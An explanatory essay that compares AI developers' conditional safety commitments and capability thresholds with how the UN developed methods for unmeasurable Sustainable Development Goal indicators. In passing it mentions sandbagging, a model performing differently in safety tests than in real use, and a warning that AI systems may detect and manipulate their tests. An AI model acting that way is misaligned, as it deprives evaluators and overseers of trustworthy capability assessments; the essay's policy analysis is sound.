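# AI safety commitments made before anyone can measure them: lessons from the Sustainable Development Goals

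## What does it mean to make a safety commitment that cannot yet be measured?

AI safety commitments are public promises by companies or governments to take or avoid certain actions so that AI systems do not cause serious harm. In many of the commitments now in force, a developer promises to add safeguards, or to stop, once a model reaches some dangerous level of ability. Keeping such a promise requires determining whether the model has reached that level, but for several of these abilities, developers and outside experts have not agreed on how to do so.

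OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical example. It lists the capabilities that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, considers most dangerous and the safeguards each one calls for. If a model can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats, OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September 2026, though *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a revision was under way.

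Most of the terms in that promise are fairly precise, but "meaningful" is not. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means help beyond what the person would have had anyway, which OpenAI sets as unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. "Known" excludes newly invented agents. Suppose a trial found that 10% of novices completed the hard laboratory steps without the model and 16% completed them with it (the figures are invented). OpenAI's definition attaches no number to "meaningful", so two careful teams could disagree about whether that increase qualifies.

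Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has the same problem with the word "significantly". The matching threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a model's ability to "significantly help" people with, for instance, an undergraduate science degree to make and use such weapons. Anthropic acknowledges that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Its promise is also looser than OpenAI's. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, and it recommends the more ambitious standard to the whole industry but does not commit to following it alone.

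Promises of this kind are called if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it for general readers in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment, or development itself, until they are. Karnofsky calls X the "tripwire". He says the commitment reduces risk provided that developers operationalize it well, which means turning the tripwire into something a tester can check.

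### Target, indicator, method and data

Arguments about whether a pledge is "measurable" tend to mix up four things. The target is the outcome to reach or avoid, which here is that no novice makes a biological weapon with a model's help. The indicator is the quantity meant to show whether the target is being met, such as the gap in success rates between novices with and without the model. The method is the agreed definition and procedure for obtaining that quantity. It specifies whom to recruit, which harmless laboratory tasks stand in for the weapon, how long people get, what other tools they may use, and how to score them. The data are the results for one model on one date.

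A measurement method works if two competent people who follow it get comparable results. By that standard a company can have a lot of data and no method, and this is roughly the situation in biology. OpenAI tracks a risk closely only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the risk is "Measurable", and it counts biology as meeting that one. But by "Measurable" OpenAI means that it can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for harm, which is a weaker requirement than having a procedure, with a cut-off, that an outsider could repeat. OpenAI puts capabilities that don't meet the criteria in a separate list of "Research Categories", where it promises to work on threat models and better measurement. The list includes nuclear and radiological weapons, and sandbagging, which is a model's tendency to perform differently in a safety test than in real use.

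A commitment that includes a number can also be hard to measure. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that automates research, and one way to meet it is for AI progress to run at double its expected rate. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms, so "effective" scale grows by 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, so scale grows by 9 × 9 = 81 times. This indicator is well defined, but to apply it someone must estimate how fast progress would have gone without AI's help, then judge whether it is "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the difference. Anthropic (2026) records in its version history that readers asked for clearer language after the February 2026 release, because the threshold could have meant doubling either progress or researchers' productivity.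 Anthropic corrected the wording within six weeks.

Assessors have already disagreed about whether AI models had crossed a warning threshold. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's account of the risks from automated research with access to a private version of the report and a large amount of unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If there were a settled method, two assessors who share that much information should rarely disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

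### How a test result becomes a duty

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm. The ideal version for biology is easy to describe and impossible to run. Give determined people with no expertise a model, basic equipment and an instruction to produce and release a weapon, give a control group everything except the model, and compare. In the Carnegie Endowment paper Karnofsky works down from there to things that people can actually do:

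- Testers can set participants laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest parts of the work but use a harmless stand-in, such as a pathogen that does not spread between humans. This is slow and expensive.
- They can have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat channel, to learn which steps people get stuck on, and build quicker tests from the transcripts.
- They can ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. In 2024 this kind of simple test was the most common.

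The quick tests are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire. Passing them shows much less, because answering questions about a laboratory procedure is much easier than coaching a beginner through one. Quick tests therefore work well while models are weak, but stop working at about the point where models might be dangerous. Anthropic (2026) described reaching that point when it rewrote its policy in February. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

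A model may also seem less capable than it is because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools, or more capable than it is because it memorized similar problems in training.

A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, the company tests a model, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice. A model that reaches the "High" threshold must have safeguards in place before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Because the tests are imperfect, some developers act when a model seems to be getting close to a threshold.

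The duty can take effect before anyone has established that the model has reached the threshold. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The firm rating came on September 1, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported benchmark scores and expert-led assessments and designated a model Critical for the first time. A commitment without an agreed measure can therefore still affect what a developer does, but the effect here depended on how OpenAI chose to treat its uncertainty. Another developer with the same evidence and the same wording could have waited for a firm rating before pausing any work.

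### From voluntary pledges to law

In July 2023, seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made a set of voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to have people inside and outside the company test models before release. Researchers have since scored the companies on these commitments. The companies promised to carry out activities such as testing, but they set no level of model capability at which they would have to do more.

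A company's safety framework sets out its thresholds, how it will test for them, and what it will do when a model reaches one. METR proposed the idea in 2023, Anthropic published its first policy that September, and OpenAI followed in December.

In May 2024 the practice became nearly an international norm. At a summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also agreed to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company could choose its own thresholds. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's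 *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve included capability thresholds, and eight included conditions for halting development.

Legislators then built on the companies' documents. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. California now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they are meeting the AI Act's requirements. Signatories commit to defining tiers of risk that "are measurable", including at least one that the model has not reached. This requirement does not supply a method of measurement, so where none exists, developers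 still have to improvise one. Companies have also begun to keep separate documents for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices line up with the California and EU rules, while its Preparedness Framework remained the basis for internal decisions.

### Why the promise comes before the measure

The plainest reason to make a commitment before anyone can measure it is timing. The Seoul commitments came ten months after the White House ones. Good measurement methods take much longer to develop, as Anthropic's laboratory trial illustrates, and the political mood can change in the meantime. By February 2026, Anthropic judged that policy had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had yet to gain real traction at the US federal level. Anyone who had waited in 2023 for the tests to be ready would have had to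 seek signatures in a much less friendly political climate.

A conditional promise is also easier to agree on, because people can support it without first settling whether or when a dangerous capability will arrive. Karnofsky points out that those who expect the capability soon also expect the commitment to bring real safeguards soon, while those who doubt it will ever arrive expect the commitment to require little more than some testing. Vague wording probably helps, since a precise threshold would give both groups something specific to dispute.

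A developer may also commit to something it cannot yet measure in the hope that this will lead to a way of measuring it. The commitment gives the people who design evaluations a clear question to answer, and the developer can try several ways of answering it. Anthropic took this approach in 2023, when it defined the nearer safety levels in detail and deliberately left the higher ones largely blank, to fill in as it learned more. The results so far are mixed. By Anthropic's own account, the policy led it to build better safeguards against biological misuse. But the company found the preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and its uncertainty about whether models had passed them weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act.

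### The comparison with the Sustainable Development Goals

Governments did something similar on a far larger scale in September 2015, when the member states of the United Nations adopted the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs). The 17 goals cover subjects from poverty and health to oceans and justice, and are divided into 169 targets, most of them due by 2030. Some targets had well-established measures. For example, one target is to bring maternal deaths below 70 per 100,000 live births worldwide, a ratio statisticians had been estimating for decades. But about a third of the indicators used to track the targets had no established method of measurement, and the UN openly classified these as "Tier III".

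The SDGs are a useful comparison because countries also adopted them before methods existed to measure all of them, and there is now more than a decade of records. Those records show which of the missing methods were developed, how long that took, and whether countries then collected the data. AI pledges have barely three years of history, and their hardest thresholds are only now starting to apply.

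There are, however, good reasons to doubt the comparison. Most SDG indicators describe slow-moving conditions in whole countries, so a method that takes five years to develop is still useful when it arrives. In AI, five years covers many generations of models. A missing SDG indicator leaves a gap in a progress report, whereas a missing capability measure leaves a developer to decide whether its own commitment has taken effect, when a product launch depends on the answer. Anthropic also warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate their tests, which is not a problem when measuring something like maternal mortality. If the UN's methods came late mainly because national statistics are slow and expensive to gather, the SDG record has little to offer AI developers. It would be much more relevant if the delays came from loose wording, or from nobody being responsible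 for fixing that wording.

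## How did the SDGs come to have targets that nobody could measure?

Diplomats wrote the targets in loose language, and statisticians began looking for ways to measure them only afterwards. By then, most governments refused to reopen the text.

The diplomats worked in the Open Working Group (OWG), which governments agreed to create at a UN conference in Rio de Janeiro in 2012. The group had thirty seats, most of them shared by two or three countries, and met thirteen times between March 2013 and July 2014. In the first eight sessions, it mainly heard from experts. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a think tank that reports on UN negotiations, described what followed in *13th Session of the UN General Assembly's (UNGA) OWG on SDGs* (2014). In the spring of 2014, governments and civil society groups proposed more than 300 targets. A draft in early June had 212.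 The last reading ran from noon on Friday, July 18, until 3:45 the next morning, and on Saturday afternoon the exhausted delegates approved 17 goals and 169 targets.

The negotiators were not aiming for precise targets. Macharia Kamau, Kenya's ambassador and one of the working group's two chairs, opened the final session by warning delegates that they could hardly hope for wording precise enough to satisfy every country, and reminded them that the text would not be legally binding. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Open Working Group of the General Assembly* (2014) describes the targets as "aspirational", lets each government set its own national versions, and leaves the indicators for later. Nine targets contain a blank because the negotiators had agreed that something should rise or fall but not by how much. Target 4.6, for example, was for all youth and "at least [x] per cent of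 adults" to achieve literacy and numeracy by 2030.

In September 2014 the UN General Assembly (2014) made this proposal the basis for the new goals, leaving a final year of negotiation. The following March, Kamau and the Irish ambassador, David Donoghue, now leading the talks, suggested revising 19 targets. According to tralac's *UN post-2015 talks focus on draft sustainable development goals*, Kamau said that some targets needed "tweaking" so that they could be measured and would not conflict with other agreements. Many delegates objected. IISD reported warnings against tampering with a delicate political balance, and Third World Network, an advocacy group, described the main blocs of developing countries as opposed to any change. Developed countries were keen to revisit the goals, so opponents may well have suspected that edits presented as technical would open the goals to renegotiation.

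The two ambassadors circulated a new version in May, covering 21 targets. IISD (2015) reported that they had replaced every "x%" with either a number or a general phrase such as "substantially increase". In the agenda that governments adopted that September, some form of "substantial" filled all nine blanks. The literacy target, for instance, is now for "a substantial proportion of adults". This was arguably worse than leaving the blanks, since an [x] at least shows that a number is missing. The words "meaningful" and "significantly" in the AI developers' thresholds are vague in the same way.

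### What the statisticians had offered

Statisticians had been giving advice all along. The Inter-Agency and Expert Group on SDG Indicators (IAEG-SDGs), which later chose the indicators, listed their contributions in *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026). A UN team advised in 2013 that targets should be quantifiable and have deadlines wherever possible. That December, chief statisticians met the diplomats to discuss measurement. By March 2014 an advisory group had supplied 29 statistical notes on the policy issues under discussion, with possible indicators, existing methods and gaps in the data. In June the same group matched indicators to the draft targets and assessed whether countries had the data.

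The last and most systematic warning came from national statistical offices. In December 2014 Kamau and Donoghue asked for a preliminary list of indicators by March. Experts from international agencies proposed 304, and statistical offices in 70 countries graded them from A (best) to C (worst) on feasibility, suitability and relevance to the target, in that order. IISD (2015) reported that only 16% of the indicators got AAA, while the largest group, 31%, got CBB. That grade meant that countries would struggle to produce the figures even with a strong effort, that the indicator needed more discussion, and that it was only somewhat relevant. Another 28% got BBB, so well over half of the indicators did not get a single A.

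By then the OWG had been finished for eight months, so the grades could affect the choice of indicators but hardly the targets. Bad timing was only part of the problem, though, because the 29 notes arrived while the diplomats were still drafting. The IAEG-SDGs blames the statisticians' lack of a formal role. The statisticians volunteered material or answered requests at short notice, and nobody had to act on what they sent. This is their own account, and one would expect statisticians to conclude that they should have had more say. But they had also limited their own influence by insisting throughout that they should not define or alter goals that governments had negotiated. With a formal role, they would probably have caught some careless drafting, but the diplomats would still have preferred vague words, mainly because nearly every government could accept them.

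### Nine months to find indicators

In March 2015 the UN Statistical Commission, where the world's chief statisticians agree on common standards, created the IAEG-SDGs, a group of 27 national statistical offices with international agencies and civil society as observers. The group first met in June and had to deliver a complete set of indicators by the following March. Governments had not yet formally adopted the goals when the group started work, but they had made clear that they would not change the targets in substance. Governments then wrote into the final agenda that the indicators must preserve the targets' "political balance, integration and ambition". Statisticians who thought a target was unmeasurable could therefore look for a better indicator but could not propose changing the target.

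The group hoped to find one indicator for each target but soon gave up, because many targets covered several subjects. Between August and December it held three public consultations and received over 12,000 comments from more than 400 organizations. Political pressure continued, with some members under instructions from their governments to oppose sensitive indicators and some international agencies lobbying national ministries for indicators whose methods the group doubted. In March 2016 the Commission accepted the group's list as a practical starting point and adopted a refined version a year later.

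The targets gave the group little guidance. By a count that the IAEG-SDGs cite, only about 30% of the targets (roughly 50 of the 169) state a quantity to be reached. One of these is to conserve at least 10% of coastal and marine areas by 2020. But target 16.5 is to "substantially reduce corruption and bribery in all their forms". If good surveys showed the share of people who had paid a bribe falling from 20% to 17% (invented figures), nobody could say whether the world had met that target.

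A target can lack either a quantity to reach or a method for measuring it. In the bribery example, the method works, but the target doesn't set the level that counts as success. Target 12.3 sets a clear quantity, to halve the food that shops and consumers waste per person, but someone still has to work out how to estimate the waste.

People did not even agree on what they wanted to measure for "sustainable agriculture." Target 2.4 covers farming practices that raise productivity, maintain ecosystems, help farms adapt to climate change and disasters, and improve the soil. A farm can do well on one of these aims and badly on another. Heavy fertilizer use, for example, may raise the harvest but pollute the river. Anyone who wants a single figure has to decide how much each aim counts.

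One national statistician who took part in the work later told researchers that a ministry official in her country was upset that her office had used the wrong numbers. She could think of ten ways to produce statistics on sustainable agriculture, but he did not want any of them. He later wrote to her that he could not express what he wanted in numbers, and that perhaps there should be no number. She thought this was not for the two of them to decide. She preferred to have some figure and argue about it, because without one people think they are talking about the same thing when they are not.

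That argument arose because the diplomats had agreed on a word and left its definition to the statisticians, who had neither the time nor the authority to settle it. The cost of gathering data held back many SDG indicators, but this problem came before data collection, so more money for farm surveys would not have solved it.

### The tier system

The statisticians could not correct the targets, so they published a classification of the indicators that showed which ones nobody could yet measure. The idea came from gender statistics, where another UN expert group had sorted its indicators into three tiers in 2012, according to whether they had an agreed international definition and whether countries regularly produced the data. The IAEG-SDGs adopted this system almost unchanged. The table gives its current definitions of the tiers and the number of indicators in each tier when the Commission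 adopted the framework.

| Tier | Method | Data | Indicators at adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The concept is clear, and an international method and standards exist | Countries produce data regularly, covering at least half of the countries and half of the population in every region where the indicator is relevant | 83 |
| II | As for Tier I | Countries do not produce data regularly | 59 |
| III | No international method or standards exist yet, but someone is developing or testing them, or will do so | Not part of the definition | 83 |
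| Mixed | Different parts of the indicator belong to different tiers | Varies | 5 |

Tier III held 83 of 230 indicators, or 36%. The tiers classify indicators, not targets, so a Tier I indicator may capture only a small part of its target or belong to a target with no stated quantity.

Sorting the indicators also took some judgment. In the first attempt, in spring 2016, the UN secretariat asked international agencies to classify the indicators they worked on. It then changed about 35 of the proposed tiers, according to the IAEG-SDGs' *Introduction to Provisional Tiers of Global SDG Indicators* (2016). Some agencies had claimed Tier I or II for indicators without an agreed and tested method, and others used methods that conflicted with each other. The definition of Tier I was also looser than it later became, because it required regular data but did not specify from how many countries.

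No agency replied for 30 of the indicators. By November 2016 there were 88 Tier III indicators, and IISD (2016) named four that still had no custodian agency, including the share of people living in households with access to basic services. A custodian agency is the international body that develops an indicator's method and compiles its data. The other 84 each had an organization responsible for proposing a method, and by 2020 the group had no indicators left in Tier III.

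In the provisional figures, only 3 of the 26 health indicators were in Tier III, compared with 8 of the 10 on oceans. Health had been a main subject of the previous set of global goals, so agencies had already spent years working on how to measure it.

### The Millennium Development Goals made the opposite choice

Those earlier goals, the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs), ran from 2000 to 2015. The UN had produced them in nearly the opposite way. World leaders adopted a broad Millennium Declaration in 2000, built on values such as freedom, equality and solidarity. The next year, UN officials turned parts of it into a short list for monitoring, which eventually had 8 goals, 21 targets and 60 indicators. *The Power of Numbers* (Fukuda-Parr, Yamin and Greenstein, 2013) collected eleven case studies of how this list affected development policy. In the version published a year later, Fukuda-Parr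 and colleagues (2014) argued that the officials had kept, with very few exceptions, only targets with agreed indicators and robust data, which had pulled the goals away from the much broader Declaration.

The case studies describe how the MDGs often narrowed broader agendas. Governments had agreed on a 13-point program for women's equality in Beijing in 1995, and the MDG on gender sidelined all but one of the points. The education goal, that every child complete primary school, left out teaching quality, secondary schools and adult literacy, all of which were in an international plan that countries were already carrying out. The maternal health goal concentrated on the maternal mortality ratio and pushed aside a wider agenda on reproductive health and rights. The measures of hunger mostly tracked calories.

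The officials had introduced the list to make reporting consistent, but by 2005 the UN was telling countries to build national strategies around it. Subjects without a target then risked losing attention and money.

It is less clear how much of this was due to measurability, and some of the evidence collected by Fukuda-Parr and colleagues complicates their argument. HIV had a measurable goal, and aid for controlling HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases rose from 1% of the aid that donors assigned to particular sectors in the late 1990s to 7% in 2007–2011. The case study on HIV credits activists, who had started to win funding before the MDGs existed and who also got the disease included in them. Hunger had a numerical target too, but food crops received less than 1% of that aid throughout. The rule about robust data was also applied unevenly. Maternal mortality had a goal despite being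 notoriously hard to measure, and that goal encouraged spending on more sophisticated models of poor data while the health information systems that should have supplied better data were neglected. The goal with specific obligations for rich countries, on aid, debt and trade, had some of the vaguest targets. A lack of data can hardly explain this vagueness, since donors count their aid carefully.

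None of these authors wanted to give up numerical targets. Fukuda-Parr and Yamin (2015), in *The Power of Numbers*, accepted that global targets can mobilize support and money. They argued that any number simplifies what it measures, and that a badly chosen indicator distorts it further.

Governments designed the SDG process partly in reaction to the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs), and made it far more open and more ambitious. OpenAI's rule of closely tracking only measurable risks is closer to the MDG approach, though the company also keeps a list of other risks to study.

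The SDG goal on gender has targets on violence against women, child marriage and unpaid care work, none of which had a target under the MDGs. In the spring of 2016, 6 of the goal's 14 indicators were in Tier III, so governments had made promises that nobody could yet check. If the diplomats had kept only what statisticians could already measure, some of these subjects would probably have been left out again, and governments would have had less reason to work out how to measure them.

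## How were the missing methods developed, and which indicators were dropped?

Tier III shrank from 88 indicators in November 2016 to none by March 2020. International agencies developed methods for most of the 88, but 17 indicators never got a method, and the UN replaced or deleted them when a deadline arrived.

### How an indicator left Tier III

The IAEG-SDGs, the expert group in charge of the framework, first looked for a custodian agency for each indicator that lacked a method, then asked that agency for a work plan. According to IISD, the plans set out who would develop the method, whom they would consult, whether governments would have to approve a new international standard, and when the agency expected to finish.

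The group then reviewed the plans and followed up with the agencies. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Inter-Agency and Expert Group on Sustainable Development Goal Indicators* (2017), some plans had unclear timelines, and others described work that had not begun. In a few cases the method was already complete and data collection had started, so apparently only the paperwork remained. Agencies sent in more than 40 updated plans that year.

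Once an agency had a method, it could ask the group to move the indicator to Tier II, the class for indicators that have a method but not enough data. For about a year, agencies had to guess what the group would accept. Pietro Gennari, then chief statistician of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), recalled in 2019 that the group had at first used unwritten criteria. In March 2017, at a meeting in Ottawa, it finally issued four:

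- National statistical systems must take part in developing the method.
- The agency must test the method in at least five countries, with at least one in each region of the world.
- The agency must explain how the method became an international standard.
- The agency must document the method fully, on an agreed template.

The agency had to send its evidence, including a list of the pilot countries and their results, at least a month before a meeting. The national statisticians in the group then accepted the request or told the agency what work was still missing. Their decisions went to the UN Statistical Commission each March, but this step was largely a formality. The Commission meets for only four days, and its members are not specialists in each subject. One UN statistician told researchers that the usual idea was to have a high-level discussion and "wave things through".

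The expert group accepted 4 of 12 requests in March 2017 and 17 of 29 that November, including a follow-up call. In October 2019 it accepted 6 of 7. Agencies had probably learned what the group wanted, though the group may also have become more lenient as its deadline approached.

Custodian agencies found the pilots hardest. Another UN statistician called testing in a regionally representative sample "probably the most arduous criterion". The agencies had to pay for the tests and find countries willing to take part. Some countries could not spare the staff or money and others were reluctant, which delayed several pilots. Both countries and agencies had expected the SDGs to bring new funding for measurement, but the IAEG-SDGs concluded in 2026 that most of it never came.

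Gennari objected to the criterion about international standards on different grounds. Many UN agencies answer to bodies of governments that already have the power to approve statistical standards in their field. If one of those bodies had approved a method, it was unclear whether the expert group could overrule that decision or only confirm it.

Gennari also thought that many of the indicators reclassified before March 2017 might have failed under the later rules. A few countries had asked the group to look at some of those methods again, but it had avoided doing so while the Commission was pressing it to go faster. FAO was a custodian of many indicators, so Gennari had an interest in clearer rules, but no obvious interest in suggesting that the early approvals had been too easy.

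### Migration policy and food waste

Indicator 10.7.2, on migration policy, met all four criteria but is still open to an obvious objection. It is the second indicator for Goal 10's seventh target, which is to make migration "orderly, safe, regular and responsible", partly through well-managed policies.

The UN's population division and the International Organization for Migration (IOM) shared the work as custodians. They held 11 consultations with almost 300 participants between February 2016 and June 2018. They defined good policy using a framework that IOM had already written, and collected the data through a survey that the UN was already sending to governments. The survey covers 30 elements of the framework, and each government's score out of 100 is based on its own answers. The custodians sent a pilot version to 30 countries. The ten that replied were geographically spread out enough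 to satisfy the rules, and in November 2018 the expert group moved the indicator to Tier II after a short discussion.

Governments therefore assess their own policies through a survey. The survey is cheap, every country answers the same questions, and the pilot could show whether officials in very different countries were able to complete it. But a ministry can truthfully report that it has a policy on migrants' rights while border guards ignore the policy. In 2020 the Commission added another indicator to the same target, the number of migrants killed while trying to cross borders, which could rise in the same year as a country's policy score.

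Food loss and waste (12.3.1) raised a different problem. The target covers both losses between the farm and the shop and waste by shops and consumers, which need different methods of measurement. For losses, FAO could follow ten main products in each country and estimate what percentage disappeared in storage, transport and processing. Measuring waste requires finding out what households, restaurants and shops throw away, which few countries had ever studied.

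The UN therefore split the indicator. FAO became responsible for a food loss index and the UN Environment Programme for a food waste index. The loss index reached Tier II first, and the waste index followed before the 2020 deadline. Without the split, FAO's finished method would have been held up until the waste method was ready.

The method for measuring food waste came later than the one for food losses, even though governments had promised to halve waste and only to reduce losses by an unspecified amount. Splitting an indicator also affects the official count, because an indicator that moves to the "mixed" category leaves the Tier III column even if half of it still has no method.

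### Five years to a deadline

The counts below are from near the end of each year. The 2016 counts come from IISD, and the later ones come from the expert group's annual reports to the Commission.

| Date | Tier I | Tier II | Tier III | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | 81 | 57 | 88 | 4 |
| December 2017 | 93 | 66 | 68 | 5 |
| December 2018 | 101 | 81 | 44 | 6 |
| December 2019 | 116 | 92 | 20 | 4 |
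| December 2020 | 130 | 97 | 0 | 4 |

Progress was steady but slower than the group predicted. In its United Nations report of December 2018, the group expected more than half of the 44 indicators that still lacked a method to have one by the end of March 2019, leaving about 20. In late May, 34 still lacked one, according to IISD, and the number did not fall to 20 until December.

The number of Tier III indicators finally fell to zero because of a deadline. When the UN General Assembly adopted the indicators in 2017, it scheduled a comprehensive review for March 2020. In December 2017 the group warned that it might change or remove any indicator that still had no custodian by the time of the review. In February 2019 it published a list of measurable proxies for nine Tier III indicators.

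The review rules were broader than the original warning. The group would consider deleting any Tier III indicator whose development had stalled or had not produced the expected results, and would look for a replacement if the target had no other indicator. Any new indicator needed an agreed method and available data, and the total number of indicators had to stay about the same. So an indicator could leave Tier III by getting a method or by being dropped from the framework, and no new indicator could enter Tier III. The group told custodians to submit their evidence by early 2020.

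In late May 2019 the group opened a three-week call for proposals. The United Nations' *Report of the Inter-Agency and Expert Group on Sustainable Development Goal Indicators* (2019) records 251 proposals, of which about 100 met the criteria. The group put 53 to public consultation in August and got more than 600 responses. It later considered seven more proposals that had arrived late. The package that went to the Commission contained 36 major changes (14 replacements, 8 revisions, 8 additions and 6 deletions) and 20 minor refinements.

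One of the added indicators was total greenhouse gas emissions per year. The climate goal had gone more than four years without an emissions indicator, although the method already existed and countries had long been reporting their emissions under the UN climate treaty. China objected, arguing that the global response to climate change should focus on equity and respect each country's right to develop.

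### The tourism indicator

The most contested deletion was indicator 8.9.2, the share of tourism jobs that are in "sustainable tourism industries". Its custodian, the UN's World Tourism Organization (UNWTO), had been trying to measure sustainable tourism for about 25 years. This is difficult because someone has to decide, for example, whether a hotel's cleaners have sustainable jobs if the hotel runs on solar power but uses so much water that the nearby village's wells run dry.

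The expert group first tried to get around the problem with two simpler indicators, the number of employees in tourism and the energy that the industry uses. But the energy indicator had no agreed method either, so the group's own rules excluded it, leaving only the number of employees. The target already had an indicator for tourism's share of GDP, and the group decided that the two would provide almost the same information. An official at Statistics Canada had pointed out that without the energy figure, neither indicator would relate to sustainability. The group deleted 8.9.2. According to one of its members, the group also hoped that the deletion would push UNWTO to document and test its methods better.

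IISD's *UN Statistical Commission Adopts 36 Changes to SDG Indicators* (2020) reports that several countries objected to the proposal on the first day, and many repeated their objections when the Commission returned to it three days later. Suriname called the effects of the deletion "painful" and wanted the record to state that part of the Commission did not accept it. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM), whose members include countries that depend heavily on tourism, threatened to withhold approval of the whole revised framework.

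Stefan Schweinfest, the director of the UN Statistics Division, replied that the changes were a "package deal" and that reopening one of them would be a "dangerous path". Every country had given something up during the review, so if one took back a concession, others would want to do the same. The objectors gave way, and the Commission adopted the package "while noting concerns regarding specific indicators" (United Nations, 2020). It also asked the group to keep working on sustainable tourism.

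Deleting the indicator does not seem to have sped up work on it. UNWTO (2021) supported the Caribbean countries' request to reconsider the indicator and offered to help. CARICOM (2022) complained that no work had begun in the two years since the decision, even though the Commission had asked for it twice, and refused to support the expert group's next work program. With the indicator out of the framework, the group no longer had a Tier III entry to clear, which may have made the work easier to put off.

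In 2024, the Commission endorsed a statistical framework for measuring the sustainability of tourism, according to Clara van der Pol (2025) in *The 2025 SDG Indicator Review*. The following year it adopted an indicator that covers people employed in tourism, as UN Tourism announced in *UN adopts new tourism employment indicator to guide efforts towards the SDGs*. The indicator no longer includes the word "sustainable" and is close to what the expert group had rejected as redundant in 2019.

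### What happened to the indicators without a method

December 2017 is a good date to start counting from, because by then the four criteria were in force and the framework had settled at 232 indicators, 68 of them in Tier III.

| Outcome by March 2020 | Indicators | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The group had approved a method by December 2019 | 48 | 71% |
| The method was nearly ready in December 2019, and approval followed | 3 | 4% |
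| The Commission replaced the indicator | 12 | 18% |
| The Commission deleted the indicator | 5 | 7% |

The 48 is a net figure and may be off by one or two because some indicators have parts in different tiers. The figures in the last two rows are inferred from the United Nations' list of changes. In December 2019 the United Nations described 17 of the 20 remaining Tier III indicators as stalled or without a custodian, but did not mark which ones they were in that list. The list contains 14 replacements and 6 deletions. Two of the replaced indicators already had a method for all or part of what they measured, and one deletion removed only part of an indicator. Excluding these three leaves 12 replacements and 5 deletions, which matches the total of 17.

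About three quarters of the indicators that lacked a method got one, or closer to four fifths if we start from the 88 counted in November 2016. This was an achievement given that IAEG-SDGs members and other statisticians were used to international standards taking many years, and particularly for agencies that had received little of the money they expected.

The replacements are harder to judge. Some examples:

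| Subject of the target | Old indicator | New indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Climate planning in the least developed countries and small island states (13.b) | How many of these countries receive specialized support, and how much | How many of these countries have climate plans and strategies |
| Help for developing countries with sustainable consumption and production (12.a) | Support for research and for environmentally sound technology | Renewable energy capacity per person in developing countries |
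| Climate education (13.3) | Number of countries with climate topics in their school and university curricula | How far education systems include global citizenship and sustainable development |
| Urban planning (11.a) | Share of people living in cities that carry out development plans | Number of countries with suitable national urban policies or regional plans |
| Partnerships (17.17) | Money committed to public-private and civil society partnerships | Money committed to public-private partnerships for infrastructure |

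Two of the twelve replacements were little more than rewording. Roughly seven kept the same subject but measured something easier. For urban planning, for example, a country now counts if it has the right policy, even if few of its cities act on it. The other three measure something else, and the change to 13.b is the most troubling. The old indicator would have measured how much help poor countries were getting, mostly from richer ones, while the new one measures whether the poor countries have written their plans.

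The same replacement indicator can be an improvement for one target and a poor fit for another. The Commission used renewable energy capacity as the new indicator for two targets. It suits target 7.b, on expanding energy infrastructure in developing countries, better than the old indicator, which was partly about investment in energy efficiency. But it is poorly suited to target 12.a, which is about scientific and technological capacity.

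The group also reworded indicators outside these twelve. Some changes made a vague term measurable, which is part of developing a method. The indicator on city waste, for example, replaced "adequate final discharge" with "managed in controlled facilities". Other changes made indicators less demanding. One indicator had measured the share of national waters that countries manage with attention to the whole ecosystem, and the new version counts the countries that manage marine areas in this way. A country that does so in a tenth of its waters could now count as much as one that does so everywhere. The group classed this change as a minor refinement. It also made an indicator more demanding by assessing how far countries carry out their policies on sustainable public procurement, where the old version counted the countries that had such policies.

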